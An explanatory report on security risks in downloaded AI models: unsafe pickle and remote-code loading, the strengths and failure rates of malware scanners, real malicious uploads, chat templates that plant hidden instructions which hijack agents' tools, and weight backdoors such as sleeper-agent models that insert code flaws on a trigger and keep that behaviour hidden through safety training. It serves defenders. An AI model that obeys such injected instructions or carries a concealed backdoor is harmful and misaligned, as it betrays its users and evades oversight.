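Some repositories contain both safetensors and pickle versions of the weights. Transformers loads the safetensors version when it can, but another program may load the pickle. In Transformers, a developer can pass use_safetensors=True, which makes loading fail if there are no safetensors weights.

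Converting a pickle to safetensors protects the people who load the new file, but whoever does the conversion has to load the pickle first. That person should do so with weights_only=True, on a machine with no credentials.

### How common unsafe formats and remote code still are

Siddiq and colleagues examined five model-sharing platforms and found around 45,000 repositories with custom code. Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models at the time, so even if all of those repositories had been there, they would have made up only about 2% of its models.

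The researchers identified most of these repositories by tags and filenames, and some may load without their custom code. But counting repositories also gives obscure models the same weight as popular ones. New designs are the most likely to need remote code, and some, such as DeepSeek-R1, become very popular. A team that mostly uses established designs may never need to allow remote code, while a team that tries every new release will probably be asked to allow it often.

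Less direct evidence suggests that pickle will be around for a long time. Of the 13 options that Digregorio and colleagues compared, six use pickle in some form, including both of PyTorch's. Safetensors isn't among the 13 because the comparison included only formats that the frameworks officially recommend. Pickle is also scikit-learn's traditional format, and in a 2024 survey of Python developers that the researchers cite, scikit-learn had a usage rate of 67% and PyTorch 60%. The survey figures measure how many developers use each framework, not how many load pickles from strangers.

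Derivatives can also keep an old format in circulation, as most of those of the sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues traced did.

Many developers also misunderstand the settings. Siddiq and colleagues read more than 600 online discussions about custom loading code and found persistent confusion about what running it means. The name trust_remote_code may add to the confusion, since it could suggest a judgement about the publisher. Turning the setting on allows every Python file that the model loads to run.

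### Checking a repository before loading it

A developer can answer most of these questions from the repository's list of files, without running anything:

1. Choose a commit and look at the files in that version.
2. Note the weight formats. If there is a safetensors version, load only that one.
3. Look for Python files. If the library already supports the model's design, leave remote code off and ignore them.
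4. Open config.json, or model_index.json for a Diffusers model. Look for auto_map, names of custom classes, and the address of any other repository. If the code is in another repository, that repository needs the same checks.
5. If the model really does need remote code, read every Python file that it loads, then request exactly the commit that you read.
6. Check the version of the loading library before the first load.

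Reading the code is the hardest step, since a large model may come with thousands of lines. If nobody on the team can review them properly, it is usually better to wait until the library supports the model or to choose a different model.

| Format or feature | What can run | Safer setting |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch pickle (.pt, .pth, .bin) | Any Python function, while the file opens | PyTorch 2.6 or later with weights_only=True; safetensors if available |
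| scikit-learn pickle or joblib | Any Python function, while the file opens | Skops, after reviewing the types it lists, or ONNX |
| XGBoost pickle | Any Python function, while the file opens | XGBoost's JSON or UBJSON format |
| Keras .keras | Python code in Lambda layers | An up-to-date Keras with safe_mode=True |
| Keras .h5 | Python code in Lambda layers; safe_mode doesn't apply | A .keras version, or weights alone with model code from a trusted source |
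| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operations that can use files or the network, often during prediction | No setting makes it safe; run it as an untrusted program, without credentials |
| Safetensors | Nothing in the weights file; other files in the repository may still run code | use_safetensors=True and trust_remote_code=False |
| GGUF | The chat template | Inspect the template before use |
| Remote code in Transformers or Diffusers | Any Python that the model's configuration points to | trust_remote_code=False, with Transformers 5.3.0 or later and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later |
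| PyTorch Hub | The repository's hubconf.py and anything it imports | Read the code first and load that exact commit |

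## Scanning models for malicious code

Few teams have time to read every file of every model they download, so most rely partly on scanners, which are programs that automatically look for malicious code. Hugging Face runs several, and developers can see the results before downloading.

### What Hugging Face scans and shows

The hub scans every file in a repository whenever somebody commits a change, as Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains. The result normally appears within a few minutes as a badge beside the file. If a scanner rates any file unsafe, users also see a warning message. The results come from several scanners:

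- ClamAV is Cisco's free antivirus program. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, an older page, warns that it doesn't cover pickle attacks, but Cisco announced in August 2025 that it could now detect risky code in common model files such as .pt and .pkl.
- PickleScan, an open-source tool, extracts the names of the functions and other objects that a pickle file imports. The hub displays this list beside the file and highlights anything suspicious.
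- Protect AI and JFrog provide commercial scanners that also cover other formats, including Keras.
- VirusTotal is a service that analyses suspicious files. VirusTotal (2025) added its results to the hub's file pages in October 2025, with links to its full public reports.

A file without a badge may still be waiting for a scan, or the scan may have failed. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based files. For 685 of these, or 7%, the hub had no valid scan result. The most popular of the 685 came from IBM's Granite team and had 2.6 million downloads a month. The researchers inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but a developer could have mistaken the lack of a warning for a passed scan.

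Of the files with a result, the hub labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The "caution" label is of little use to developers because it applies to a third of popular pickle files. The "unsafe" label was no more useful here, because all 21 files turned out to be harmless.

### Lists of forbidden functions

A scanner can check a pickle file without running it by comparing the names of the functions the file calls with a list of dangerous ones, called a denylist. PickleScan and Protect AI's free tool ModelScan mainly work this way. PickleScan typically takes less than a tenth of a second per model.

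One weakness is that nobody can list every dangerous function. Python and the machine-learning libraries contain a huge number of them, and an obscure one may do the same job as a well-known one. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports a test of this weakness in which Hugging Face's scanners failed to detect a malicious pickle uploaded to a test repository on the hub. Hugging Face describes its lists as a best effort and leaves the final decision to the user.

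Attackers have also evaded the scanners. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face hadn't flagged as unsafe. The models had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub*. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved PickleScan.

Denylists also produce false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. One is getattr, which fetches part of an object by name. An attacker can use it to fetch the function that runs system commands, but YOLO models use it to fetch "forward", the function that passes an image through the network. A scanner that checks only for the name getattr can't distinguish these uses. Most of the 21 harmless files that the hub flagged as unsafe were fine-tuned YOLO models of this kind.

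JFrog (2025) examined all the models that Hugging Face marked unsafe because of pickle scanning and concluded that more than 96% were false alarms. JFrog published this figure to promote its own scanner, so it had an interest in a high number. However, Qin and colleagues, who had no scanner to sell, found 21 false alarms out of 21, which makes JFrog's figure easier to believe. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked "suspicious", including a legitimate model with three million monthly downloads, and warned that users would learn to ignore the label.

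A longer denylist catches more attacks but also flags more harmless models. Qin and colleagues tested several scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. ModelScan couldn't read about a fifth of the files. Among the rest, it flagged 4.9% of the harmless models and missed 8.4% of the malicious ones. PickleScan caught every malicious model it managed to scan, but flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones. These false-alarm rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary models, since most of the harmless sample came from files that the hub had either failed to scan or wrongly marked unsafe.

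### Lists of permitted functions

The opposite approach is an allowlist, which permits certain functions and blocks everything else, so an attacker gains nothing by finding an obscure function. PyTorch's weights_only setting works like this.

Some harmless models need functions that aren't on the list. In *PickleBall*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) checked 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their weights only as pickle. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model wouldn't load with PyTorch's default list. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a single month.

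One such model, ner-english-fast, finds names of people and places in English text and has had more than a million downloads. Developers load it with the flair library. Flair's models use functions that PyTorch doesn't permit, so flair's loading function turned the protection off. Users then had to rely on the hub's pickle scanner, which warned them about suspicious imports. To establish that the model was harmless, the researchers had to check its operations by hand and read flair's source code, which few users would do.

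Fickling, Trail of Bits' scanner, also uses an allowlist. The default list permits little more than basic Python types, so Fickling flagged 99.5% of the harmless models in Qin and colleagues' test.

Kellas and colleagues tried to solve this by making a separate list for each library:

1. Their tool, PickleBall, analyses the library's source code to find out what kinds of object its models contain, including objects inside other objects.
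2. It works out which functions Python needs to rebuild those objects, and puts only these on the list.
3. When a developer loads a model made with that library, PickleBall takes the place of Python's pickle reader and blocks anything that isn't on the list.

In tests on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, PickleBall blocked every malicious model and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones. It added about 2.6% to the loading time. PyTorch's setting loaded 22% fewer harmless models than PickleBall.

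PickleBall still rejected 51 harmless models, 36 of them YOLO models. If a fifth of harmless models don't load, some developers will turn the protection off, as flair's maintainers did. An attacker might also combine permitted functions to do something harmful, though Kellas and colleagues reasonably argue that this is harder than calling any function at will.

### Judging how a model uses a function

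Qin and colleagues took a different approach with their scanner, DITTO, which simulates a pickle's instructions without carrying out the risky ones and records what the file would do with each function that isn't on PyTorch's list. It then removes the routine steps and asks a language model whether the rest looks like normal loading. DITTO should accept a getattr call that fetches "forward" from a YOLO model, but raise an alarm if the file gives a string of hidden code to a function that runs it.

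On the researchers' own benchmark, DITTO caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven of the 959 harmless ones, or 0.7%. It took an average of 4.2 seconds to scan each model. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 malicious models, most of which demonstrated an attack without doing damage. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it made no mistakes.

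An attacker could also write text into the model file to persuade the language model that the code is safe. This failed against DITTO in one preliminary test, which is weak evidence. DITTO reads only pickle, so it can't check for a malicious Keras layer or TensorFlow operation.

### Watching the model run

A scanner can run the model on an isolated machine and record what happens, instead of judging which functions are dangerous. Code that steals a password has to read the password and send it somewhere, whichever functions it uses.

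*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, November 2026) describes a system of this kind called ModelShield. It records system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. The main problem is that an ordinary model also triggers thousands of these calls. PyTorch itself opens files and starts processes, and a scanner has to separate that activity from anything the model's author added. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged by an earlier system that lacked this context were false alarms.

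ModelShield handles a model in these steps:

1. It identifies the file format and chooses a suitable environment. It then makes up an input of the right kind, such as a random image for an image model.
2. It loads the model and runs it on that input. Wrappers around the framework's functions mark when loading or prediction begins.
3. A monitor inside the Linux kernel records each system call and links it to the loading or prediction step that caused it. The link carries over to any new processes that the model starts.
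4. ModelShield compares the sequence of calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour, including password theft, cryptocurrency mining and ransomware.

A pattern usually requires several connected actions. One pattern for stealing credentials, for example, matches only if a model opens a private key file, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data over that connection. Opening the file isn't enough, because ordinary software sometimes opens sensitive files too. ModelShield also compares the amount of data read with the amount sent.

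ModelShield supports 36 file formats. In a test with 29 published ways of hiding an attack from scanners, it detected every one, while none of the four existing tools detected them all. However, a model has to do something harmful during the test for ModelShield to notice. On PickleBall's collection, it flagged none of the 252 harmless models but only 47 of the 84 malicious ones. Most of the 37 misses aren't very worrying:

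- 23 ran but did no harm. Of these, 16 just printed a message.
- Nine didn't suit the test machine. Five needed missing packages, and ModelShield detected all five once the researchers had installed them. The other four were for Windows.
- Four had errors or missing files that stopped the payload from working.
- One contained no payload and was in the malicious set by mistake. Qin and colleagues reached the same conclusion about it.

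The Windows cases are more serious because the same payload might work on a developer's laptop. ModelShield can also miss a payload that waits for a certain date, input or type of machine. Adrian Wood's models would have been hard to detect because of their address check, although a monitor could still have recorded them contacting Wood's server.

### What ModelShield found on three hubs

Ali and Case used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded between March 25 and May 5, 2026: 105,000 from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face.

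Only two of the 41 were real-world malware. One, LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model, was presented as a Qwen2 model but opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. The file was only 10.2 kB, while the weights should have taken up about 300 MB, so anyone who checked its size could have seen that it contained no model. Hugging Face removed it within two days of the researchers' report.

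The other, cgruzicka/test-lora-weights, imitated an adapter. It collected user names, machine details and environment variables, then sent them to outside servers. It had no recorded downloads.

Most of the remaining models look like tests by security researchers or bounty hunters. At least 31 of the 41 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no downloads when ModelShield found them. They contain code that runs without permission, so counting them as malicious is defensible, but they were unlikely to hurt anyone.

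The scan found no malicious models on ModelScope or Kaggle, but this doesn't show that either hub is safer than Hugging Face. At Hugging Face's rate, 40,000 models would have included about 16 malicious ones, so finding none is a clear difference. However, bounty hunters have more reason to upload tests to Hugging Face. If only the two pieces of real malware count, the expected number falls to 0.8, and the chance of finding none is nearly even.

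The researchers also ran four existing tools on the 41 models. The table adds their results on PickleBall's collection.

| Tool | Caught, of the 41 | Caught, of PickleBall's 84 | Harmless models flagged, of 252 | Median time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 (29%) | 75 | 16 | 2.3 seconds |
| PickleScan | 23 (56%) | 79 | 16 | 0.07 seconds |
| Fickling | 33 (80%) | 2 | 252 | 0.06 seconds |
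| ModelAudit | 38 (93%) | 82 | 91 | 2.5 seconds |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 | 12.3 seconds |

ModelShield's perfect score on the 41 models is meaningless because the set contains only models that ModelShield caught. The comparison also puts ModelScan and PickleScan at a disadvantage, since many of the models' names suggest that someone built them specifically to evade those two tools.

Fickling caught only two of PickleBall's 84 malicious models because it couldn't read PyTorch's archive files, but Qin and colleagues tested it on mostly the same models and found that it missed almost none. The difference probably comes from how each team set it up. A published catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform in another system.

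For a fairer check on ModelShield, Ali and Case ran the four other tools on 10,000 of the models and inspected the 565 that at least one tool flagged. Eight were malicious, and ModelShield had caught five of them. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before the payload could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing with it. If ModelShield missed the same proportion of malicious models across the full set of 105,000, that set contained about 66, though eight cases are too few for a precise estimate.

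Hugging Face's own scanner had fully flagged six of the 41 models and partly flagged a seventh when Ali and Case looked, but PickleScan caught 23 when the researchers ran it themselves. The hub may have been running an older version of PickleScan, or it may have given some of the models only a milder label. All seven flagged models, including the adapter that collected data from its victims' machines, were still on the hub in September 2026, so a warning doesn't mean that Hugging Face is about to remove a model.

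ModelShield is slower than the other tools, but a hub could still use it to scan every new model. It scanned half the models in 12.3 seconds or less and 90% in less than 35.5 seconds, not counting download time. One copy of the system can process about 4,856 models a day. Cisco reported in August 2025 that Hugging Face was gaining a model every seven seconds, or about 12,300 a day, so three copies could have kept up with new models. Rescanning every change to existing models would require more copies.

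Ali and Case kept ModelShield running on Hugging Face until August 19. It scanned 224,164 models in this period and found another 105 malicious ones, again including two real pieces of malware. One was disguised as a small language model called MiniLM. ModelShield detected it within an hour of its upload, but by then it already had 126 downloads.

### Why counts of malicious models differ so much

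Other scans have produced very different totals. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes MalHug, a system the researchers built for Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company that keeps its own copy of Hugging Face. MalHug extracts the code from model files, traces how data moves through it, and looks for known attack patterns. Over more than three months, it checked more than 705,000 models and found 91 that were malicious. It also found nine malicious scripts among 176,000 datasets.

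Protect AI's total is much larger. Its *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company's scanner, Guardian, had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models by April 1, 2025.

| Scan | What it covered | What it counted | Models found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelShield | 105,000 Hugging Face uploads from six weeks of 2026 | Models that did something harmful when they ran | 41 | 1 in 2,600 |
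| MalHug | Over 705,000 models on Ant Group's copy of the hub | Models whose code behaved like a known attack | 91 | 1 in 7,700 |
| Guardian | 1.41 million repositories up to April 2025 | Models with any unsafe or suspicious issue | 51,700 | 1 in 27 |

Most of the gap comes from differing definitions. Protect AI treats any code that can run without the user's permission as unsafe, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. ModelShield ignores a risky function unless the model does something harmful with it. The figure of 352,000 is also especially misleading as a count of malicious models because it counts issues, and each flagged model had nearly seven on average.

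The difference between ModelShield's rate and MalHug's is smaller and may not mean that attacks became more common. The tools cover different formats, and MalHug checked years of accumulated models while ModelShield checked only new ones. Test uploads probably also contribute to the difference. In October 2024, Protect AI began paying outside researchers for new ways to attack through model files, and by the following April it had received more than 200 reports. Some of the models with "bypass" in their names may be submissions to this or similar programmes.

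Düzgün found even fewer in November 2026, five malicious models in nearly 3.3 million repositories, but that scan looked for harm in GGUF files and their chat templates.

Ali and Case found four real pieces of malware in about five months. Although ModelShield will have missed some, that count is more useful for judging how many models are dangerous to developers than these totals, none of which is a good estimate.

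### Why most alarms are false

Malicious models are so rare that even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. Take the 105,000 Hugging Face uploads and assume that exactly 41 are malicious. Suppose a scanner catches 93% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- Real alarms: 0.93 × 41 ≈ 38
- False alarms: 0.01 × 104,959 ≈ 1,050
- Share of alarms that are real: 38 ÷ (38 + 1,050) ≈ 3.5%

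If only the two pieces of real malware count, and the scanner catches both, about one alarm in 540 is for real malware.

The 1% is an assumption, and a generous one for the older scanners. When Ali and Case ran four of them on 10,000 models, the tools together wrongly flagged 5.6% of the harmless ones. Reducing false alarms makes a large difference:

| Harmless models wrongly flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
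|---|---|---|
| 5.6% | About 5,900 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1,050 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 27% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 78% |

Raising the catch rate from 93% to 100% would add only three real alarms, so a team choosing between scanners should ask about false alarms as well as the catch rate, which vendors are more likely to advertise.

The share also depends on which models a team scans. With the 93% and 1% rates, an alarm multiplies the odds that a model is malicious by 93. For a random upload, those odds are about 1 to 2,560 before an alarm and about 1 to 28 after it. If a developer already puts the chance at 1 in 20, perhaps because an unknown account published the model last week under a famous name, an alarm raises it to about 83%. A well-known YOLO model is probably still very unlikely to be malicious after the same alarm.

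### What a clean scan shows

In the example with 41 malicious models, the scanner passes about 104,000 models, three of them malicious. A clean scan, which is free for the developer, therefore lowers the chance that a random upload is malicious from 1 in 2,600 to roughly 1 in 35,000.

But that average doesn't apply to a careful attacker's model. Anyone can run the free scanners at home, or upload a file to a test account, see what the hub reports, and change the file until the warnings stop. A clean result is therefore least reliable for models from the attackers who worked hardest to evade detection.

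A clean result also applies only to the files and the kinds of attack that the scanner covers. A pickle scanner doesn't examine Python files in the repository, and scanning a model's code doesn't reveal a backdoor in its weights. A script like the fake Privacy Filter's can keep its payload elsewhere. The hub scans a file when somebody commits it, so the result for an old file may predate improvements to the scanners, but a team can run a current scanner on its own copy.

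A developer should check that the file is labeled "safe" for the exact commit the team will load, since the lack of a warning could mean that the scan failed.

### Acting on an alarm

An alarm is a reason to stop and look, even though it is probably false. The check takes a few minutes in most cases:

1. Leave the file unopened. Note the commit, the file and the scanner that flagged it, then read the scanner's report.
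2. If the publisher is trustworthy and the alarm concerns only a pickle file, load the safetensors version if there is one.
3. If there is only a pickle, find out how it uses the suspicious function. Fickling and pickletools can both show this. Fetching part of the model's own code is normal. A model has no good reason to run system commands or contact a server while it loads.
4. Compare the file's size with what the model should need, as a 10 kB file can't hold a language model.
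5. Check the publisher again.
6. If nobody on the team can explain the function, choose another model, and report the file to the hub if it looks malicious.

If someone loaded the file before the scanner flagged it, the team should assume the payload may have run and investigate the machine as well as the model.

An automatic rule can block files marked "unsafe" until someone has reviewed them. Also blocking files marked "caution" would stop about a third of popular pickle files, and developers would soon look for ways around the rule. It is simpler to accept only safetensors by default and review the exceptions. Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025, but Qin and colleagues found it in only 9.3% of the popular repositories created in the year to June 2026. A team that mostly uses recent models would therefore have few exceptions to review.

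## Checking for harm in chat templates and weights

A model can do harm even if none of its files run code when loaded. Its chat template can insert instructions that the user never sees, and its weights can contain a backdoor. Scanners that look for malicious code rarely detect either.

### How a template adds hidden instructions

Before every reply, the chat template combines the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and any standing instructions into the text that the model reads. It is usually a small program written in Jinja2, a language with if-statements and loops. Legitimate templates use these for tasks such as listing the tools the model can call.

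Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, describe an attacker who downloads a GGUF model, changes only the template, and publishes the result. Let T(m) be the text that the original template makes from a conversation m. The attacker's version, T′, adds a payload π when the user's latest message contains a trigger phrase τ:

- T′(m) = π followed by T(m), if the latest message contains τ
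- T′(m) = T(m), otherwise

The payload comes before the operator's instructions, in the part of the text that models are trained to give the most authority. The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can have hundreds.

The researchers tested the attack on 18 models from seven families, using four programs to run them. When the trigger appeared, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. In another test, the models included a link chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, performance didn't measurably change, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

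In repositories that don't use GGUF, the template is usually in tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same kind of attack through a template that comes with the tokenizer, so a developer who takes the weights from a well-known publisher but the tokenizer from a stranger is still at risk. Promptfoo's *Covert Template System Backdoor* advises against using detached tokenizers from unknown repositories.

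Some malicious templates are written to break out of the template engine and run code on the machine. A flaw in llama-cpp-python, CVE-2024-34359, once allowed this, and running templates in a sandbox prevents it. But a sandbox doesn't stop a template from adding a sentence to the conversation, because adding text is a normal function of templates.

Pillar Security, whose staff co-wrote the 2026 study, had described poisoned templates in July 2025 in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*. According to TechIntelPro's *Pillar Security Exposes Poisoned GGUF Templates Threat on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models, didn't consider this a direct vulnerability and left it to users to vet their models. Their position was reasonable in that the template engine was working as designed, but few users know that a template can contain anything harmful.

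### Why agents make this worse

If a poisoned model only answers questions, it does no harm until a person believes or acts on an answer. An agent, which is a program that lets a model use tools such as a web browser or a terminal, can run a hidden instruction as a command before anyone has read it.

Fogel and colleagues tested poisoned templates in 3,868 agent runs on two benchmarks. The templates took control of the agents' tools and got past every prompt-injection defense the benchmarks offered. Those defenses look for malicious instructions in what the user types or the pages and documents the agent reads, but the template puts its instruction elsewhere.

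The researchers also used poisoned templates to attack two real agent programs, BrowserUse and OpenHands. They stole credentials and inserted malicious code into software. A coding agent can therefore pass the attack on to people who have never used the model.

Choosing a more capable model may not help. The attack relies on the model's ability to follow instructions, so a model that follows them better may be easier to exploit.

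### The Malspark scan

On November 26, 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious GGUF models, which had 2,428 downloads when Düzgün published the results the next day. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. That is about one malicious model for every 45,000 GGUF repositories.

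The five models came from two accounts, both offering "uncensored" models. The download counts in the table come from ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

| Account | Models | Downloads | Whom the attack used | What had to happen next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | The user | The user ran a command that the model printed |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent with a terminal | The model obeyed, and the agent had permission to run the command |

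The Mir2k attack combined a template with malware hidden in the model file:

1. The attacker added a Windows trojan of about 11 MB to the end of each GGUF file, after the weights. Programs such as llama.cpp read only the parts of the file that its header lists, so the model worked normally.
2. The template told the model, in French, to begin every answer with a certain line for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. 黃 describes the line as looking like a technical fix.
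3. If the user pasted the line into PowerShell, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.
4. The trojan stole browser passwords, went after cryptocurrency wallets, and could record the keyboard, screen and webcam. When the computer was idle, it mined cryptocurrency.

A safetensors file couldn't have carried the trojan this way, because the loader rejects any file that the weights don't fill exactly. But the chat template that comes with the file could still be malicious.

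When a message contained "What is", the chat template in the timdedid models inserted a fake system instruction telling an agent to download a script and run it in a hidden window. The models themselves contained no trojan. Malspark couldn't obtain the script, so nobody has reported what it did. All three files were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, although one repository was named qwen3.8-cyber-uncensored. Few people would choose such a small model to run an agent, which probably limited the damage.

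The figure of more than 2,400 victims in the title of Düzgün's report is a count of downloads. The number of infections is unknown and probably much lower, because loading a file wasn't enough to infect anyone. A team that downloaded a Mir2k model can look for a folder named ollie in Windows' application data. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) warns that finding no traces doesn't prove nothing happened.

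### The dates of the two campaigns

Press reports disagree about when the Mir2k models became dangerous and when Hugging Face removed them. This is the most likely sequence:

| Date (November 2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | timdedid publishes its three models |
| 22 and 24 | Mir2k uploads its two models, with the trojan inside but clean templates |
| 26 | Mir2k changes both templates twice, about nine hours apart; Malspark scans the hub |
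| 27 | Malspark publishes its report, with all five models still online |
| 27 or 28 | Hugging Face disables all five |

黃 dates the removal to November 29, but Faisal reported it on November 28. Both give a final count of 2,807 downloads. People investigating the attack may have made some of the 379 downloads after Malspark's count.

黃 also reports that the Mir2k files were completely clean at first. But according to KIberblick, only the templates were clean, and the earlier downloads contain the trojan without the instruction that led users to run it. Someone who downloaded a model on November 23 therefore still has malware on their disk.

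A team that reviewed one of the templates on November 25 would have found nothing wrong, but pinning that version would have kept the later one out.

Removing the models from Hugging Face also didn't remove every copy. On November 29, KIberblick found one of the timdedid files on Ollama, another site that distributes models, where it had been downloaded 173 times. The file's fingerprint matched that of the malicious file in Malspark's report.

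### Backdoors in the weights

An attacker can also change the model itself, usually by training it on examples that pair a trigger with bad behaviour. For instance, a coding model might write safe code until a request names a certain company, then start to leave security holes. Another method is to edit the weights directly.

The company Mithril Security used direct editing for PoisonGPT (2023), the first well-known demonstration on a hub. It altered one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Mithril then uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name EleuterAI, without the "h". The original and altered models differed in accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points on a benchmark of toxic language.

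PoisonGPT would give the wrong answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing, without needing a secret trigger. It was still hard to detect because a standard test doesn't cover every fact, and someone who noticed the wrong answer might have taken it for an ordinary mistake.

### The proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that nobody can feasibly detect certain backdoors. Its two main results differ in what the defender can see.

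The first result applies when the defender can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker builds a signature check into the model that changes the output when one part of the input is a valid signature for the rest. To find such an input by testing, the defender would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as much of internet security does. This method protects the attacker less when a developer downloads the weights, because the check might be visible in them.

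In the second result, the defender can't detect the backdoor even with access to the weights. This result applies to random Fourier features, an older technique that transforms the data using random numbers and then trains a simple classifier on the transformed data. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. The attacker can then use that pattern to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong answer.

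*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes the clean and backdoored classifiers as computationally indistinguishable, meaning that no efficient program can tell them apart noticeably better than by guessing. This depends on the conjecture that no efficient program can solve continuous learning with errors, a problem that involves finding a hidden pattern in noisy data.

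Neither result shows that backdoors are undetectable when attackers put them into language models by ordinary training. Random Fourier features are much simpler than a language model, and a careless attacker may leave obvious traces. But if the assumptions are correct, no scanner can guarantee that every model it passes is free of backdoors.

The 2022 paper also covers ways to neutralise a backdoor while the model is running, without first detecting it. That may be a more realistic goal for defenders than certifying that the weights contain no backdoor.

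### How well detection works

Researchers have found many of the backdoors that other researchers plant. They often test detectors on a mixture of clean and deliberately poisoned models.

One detector, *BAIT* (Shen and colleagues, 2025), looks for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. A poisoned model has often learned one response so thoroughly that each word strongly predicts the next, even without the trigger. BAIT tries different first words and checks whether the model continues them with unusual confidence. It did better than five earlier methods in tests on 153 language models, which covered eight architectures and six types of attack.

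*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, a Microsoft scanner that looks for backdoors without needing to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner first prompts the model to repeat parts of its training data. It then searches those fragments for phrases that have an unusual effect on the model's attention and output. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, so a backdoor that subtly weakens different pieces of code would be harder to find.

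Anthropic reported a higher score in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to predict when the model was about to misbehave. It scored above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. But Anthropic had built the backdoored models itself and warned that backdoors that arise in other ways might not be as easy to detect.

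All these results come from backdoors that researchers made, mostly with known methods. As with malware scanners, a careful attacker can test a model against the published detectors before uploading it. Real backdoors are also presumably so rare that most alarms from scanning the whole hub would be false. A detector is therefore better suited to examining one important model closely.

### What survives fine-tuning and quantization

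Popular base models have many derivatives, so a backdoor that survives further training could spread widely.

Many backdoors planted in a model's weights survive fine-tuning. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), Kurita, Michel and Neubig poisoned models that other people would later fine-tune for tasks such as detecting spam or toxic comments, and the backdoors still worked afterward.

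In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. This backdoor and another persisted through several standard kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. When the researchers trained a model on prompts that provoked its bad behaviour, it learned to recognise its trigger more precisely, which left the behaviour better hidden.

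Fine-tuning can leave a backdoor in place. If the trigger never appears in the new training examples, the model has little reason to change how it responds to it. Longer training, or training on similar material, may still weaken the backdoor. There is no general figure for how many backdoors survive fine-tuning, so a team should assume that a model derived from a poisoned one is also poisoned until it has evidence to the contrary.

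Quantization is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, presumably including most backdoors, but it can also activate a backdoor. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues created models that behaved well at full precision and badly after conversion to GGUF.

The attack uses the information that quantization throws away. Suppose a simple method rounds every weight to the nearest whole number, so that 2.6 and 3.4 both become 3. An attacker can train a malicious model, then adjust its full-precision weights until it behaves well, without changing what any weight rounds to, so the rounded model remains malicious. GGUF's methods are more complicated, but their rounding errors are still large enough for the attack to work.

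Egashira and colleagues tested three models with nine types of GGUF quantization. The rate of insecure code differed by 88.7 percentage points between the full-precision and quantized versions. A developer who tests only the original may therefore miss harmful behaviour in the quantized copy they run. Quantizing the model in-house protects against a malicious repackager, but not against a publisher who prepared the original for this attack.

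A poisoned template can spread even more easily, because fine-tuning changes the weights but usually leaves the template unchanged, and people who convert a model to GGUF normally copy the template too.

### Whether attackers use weight backdoors

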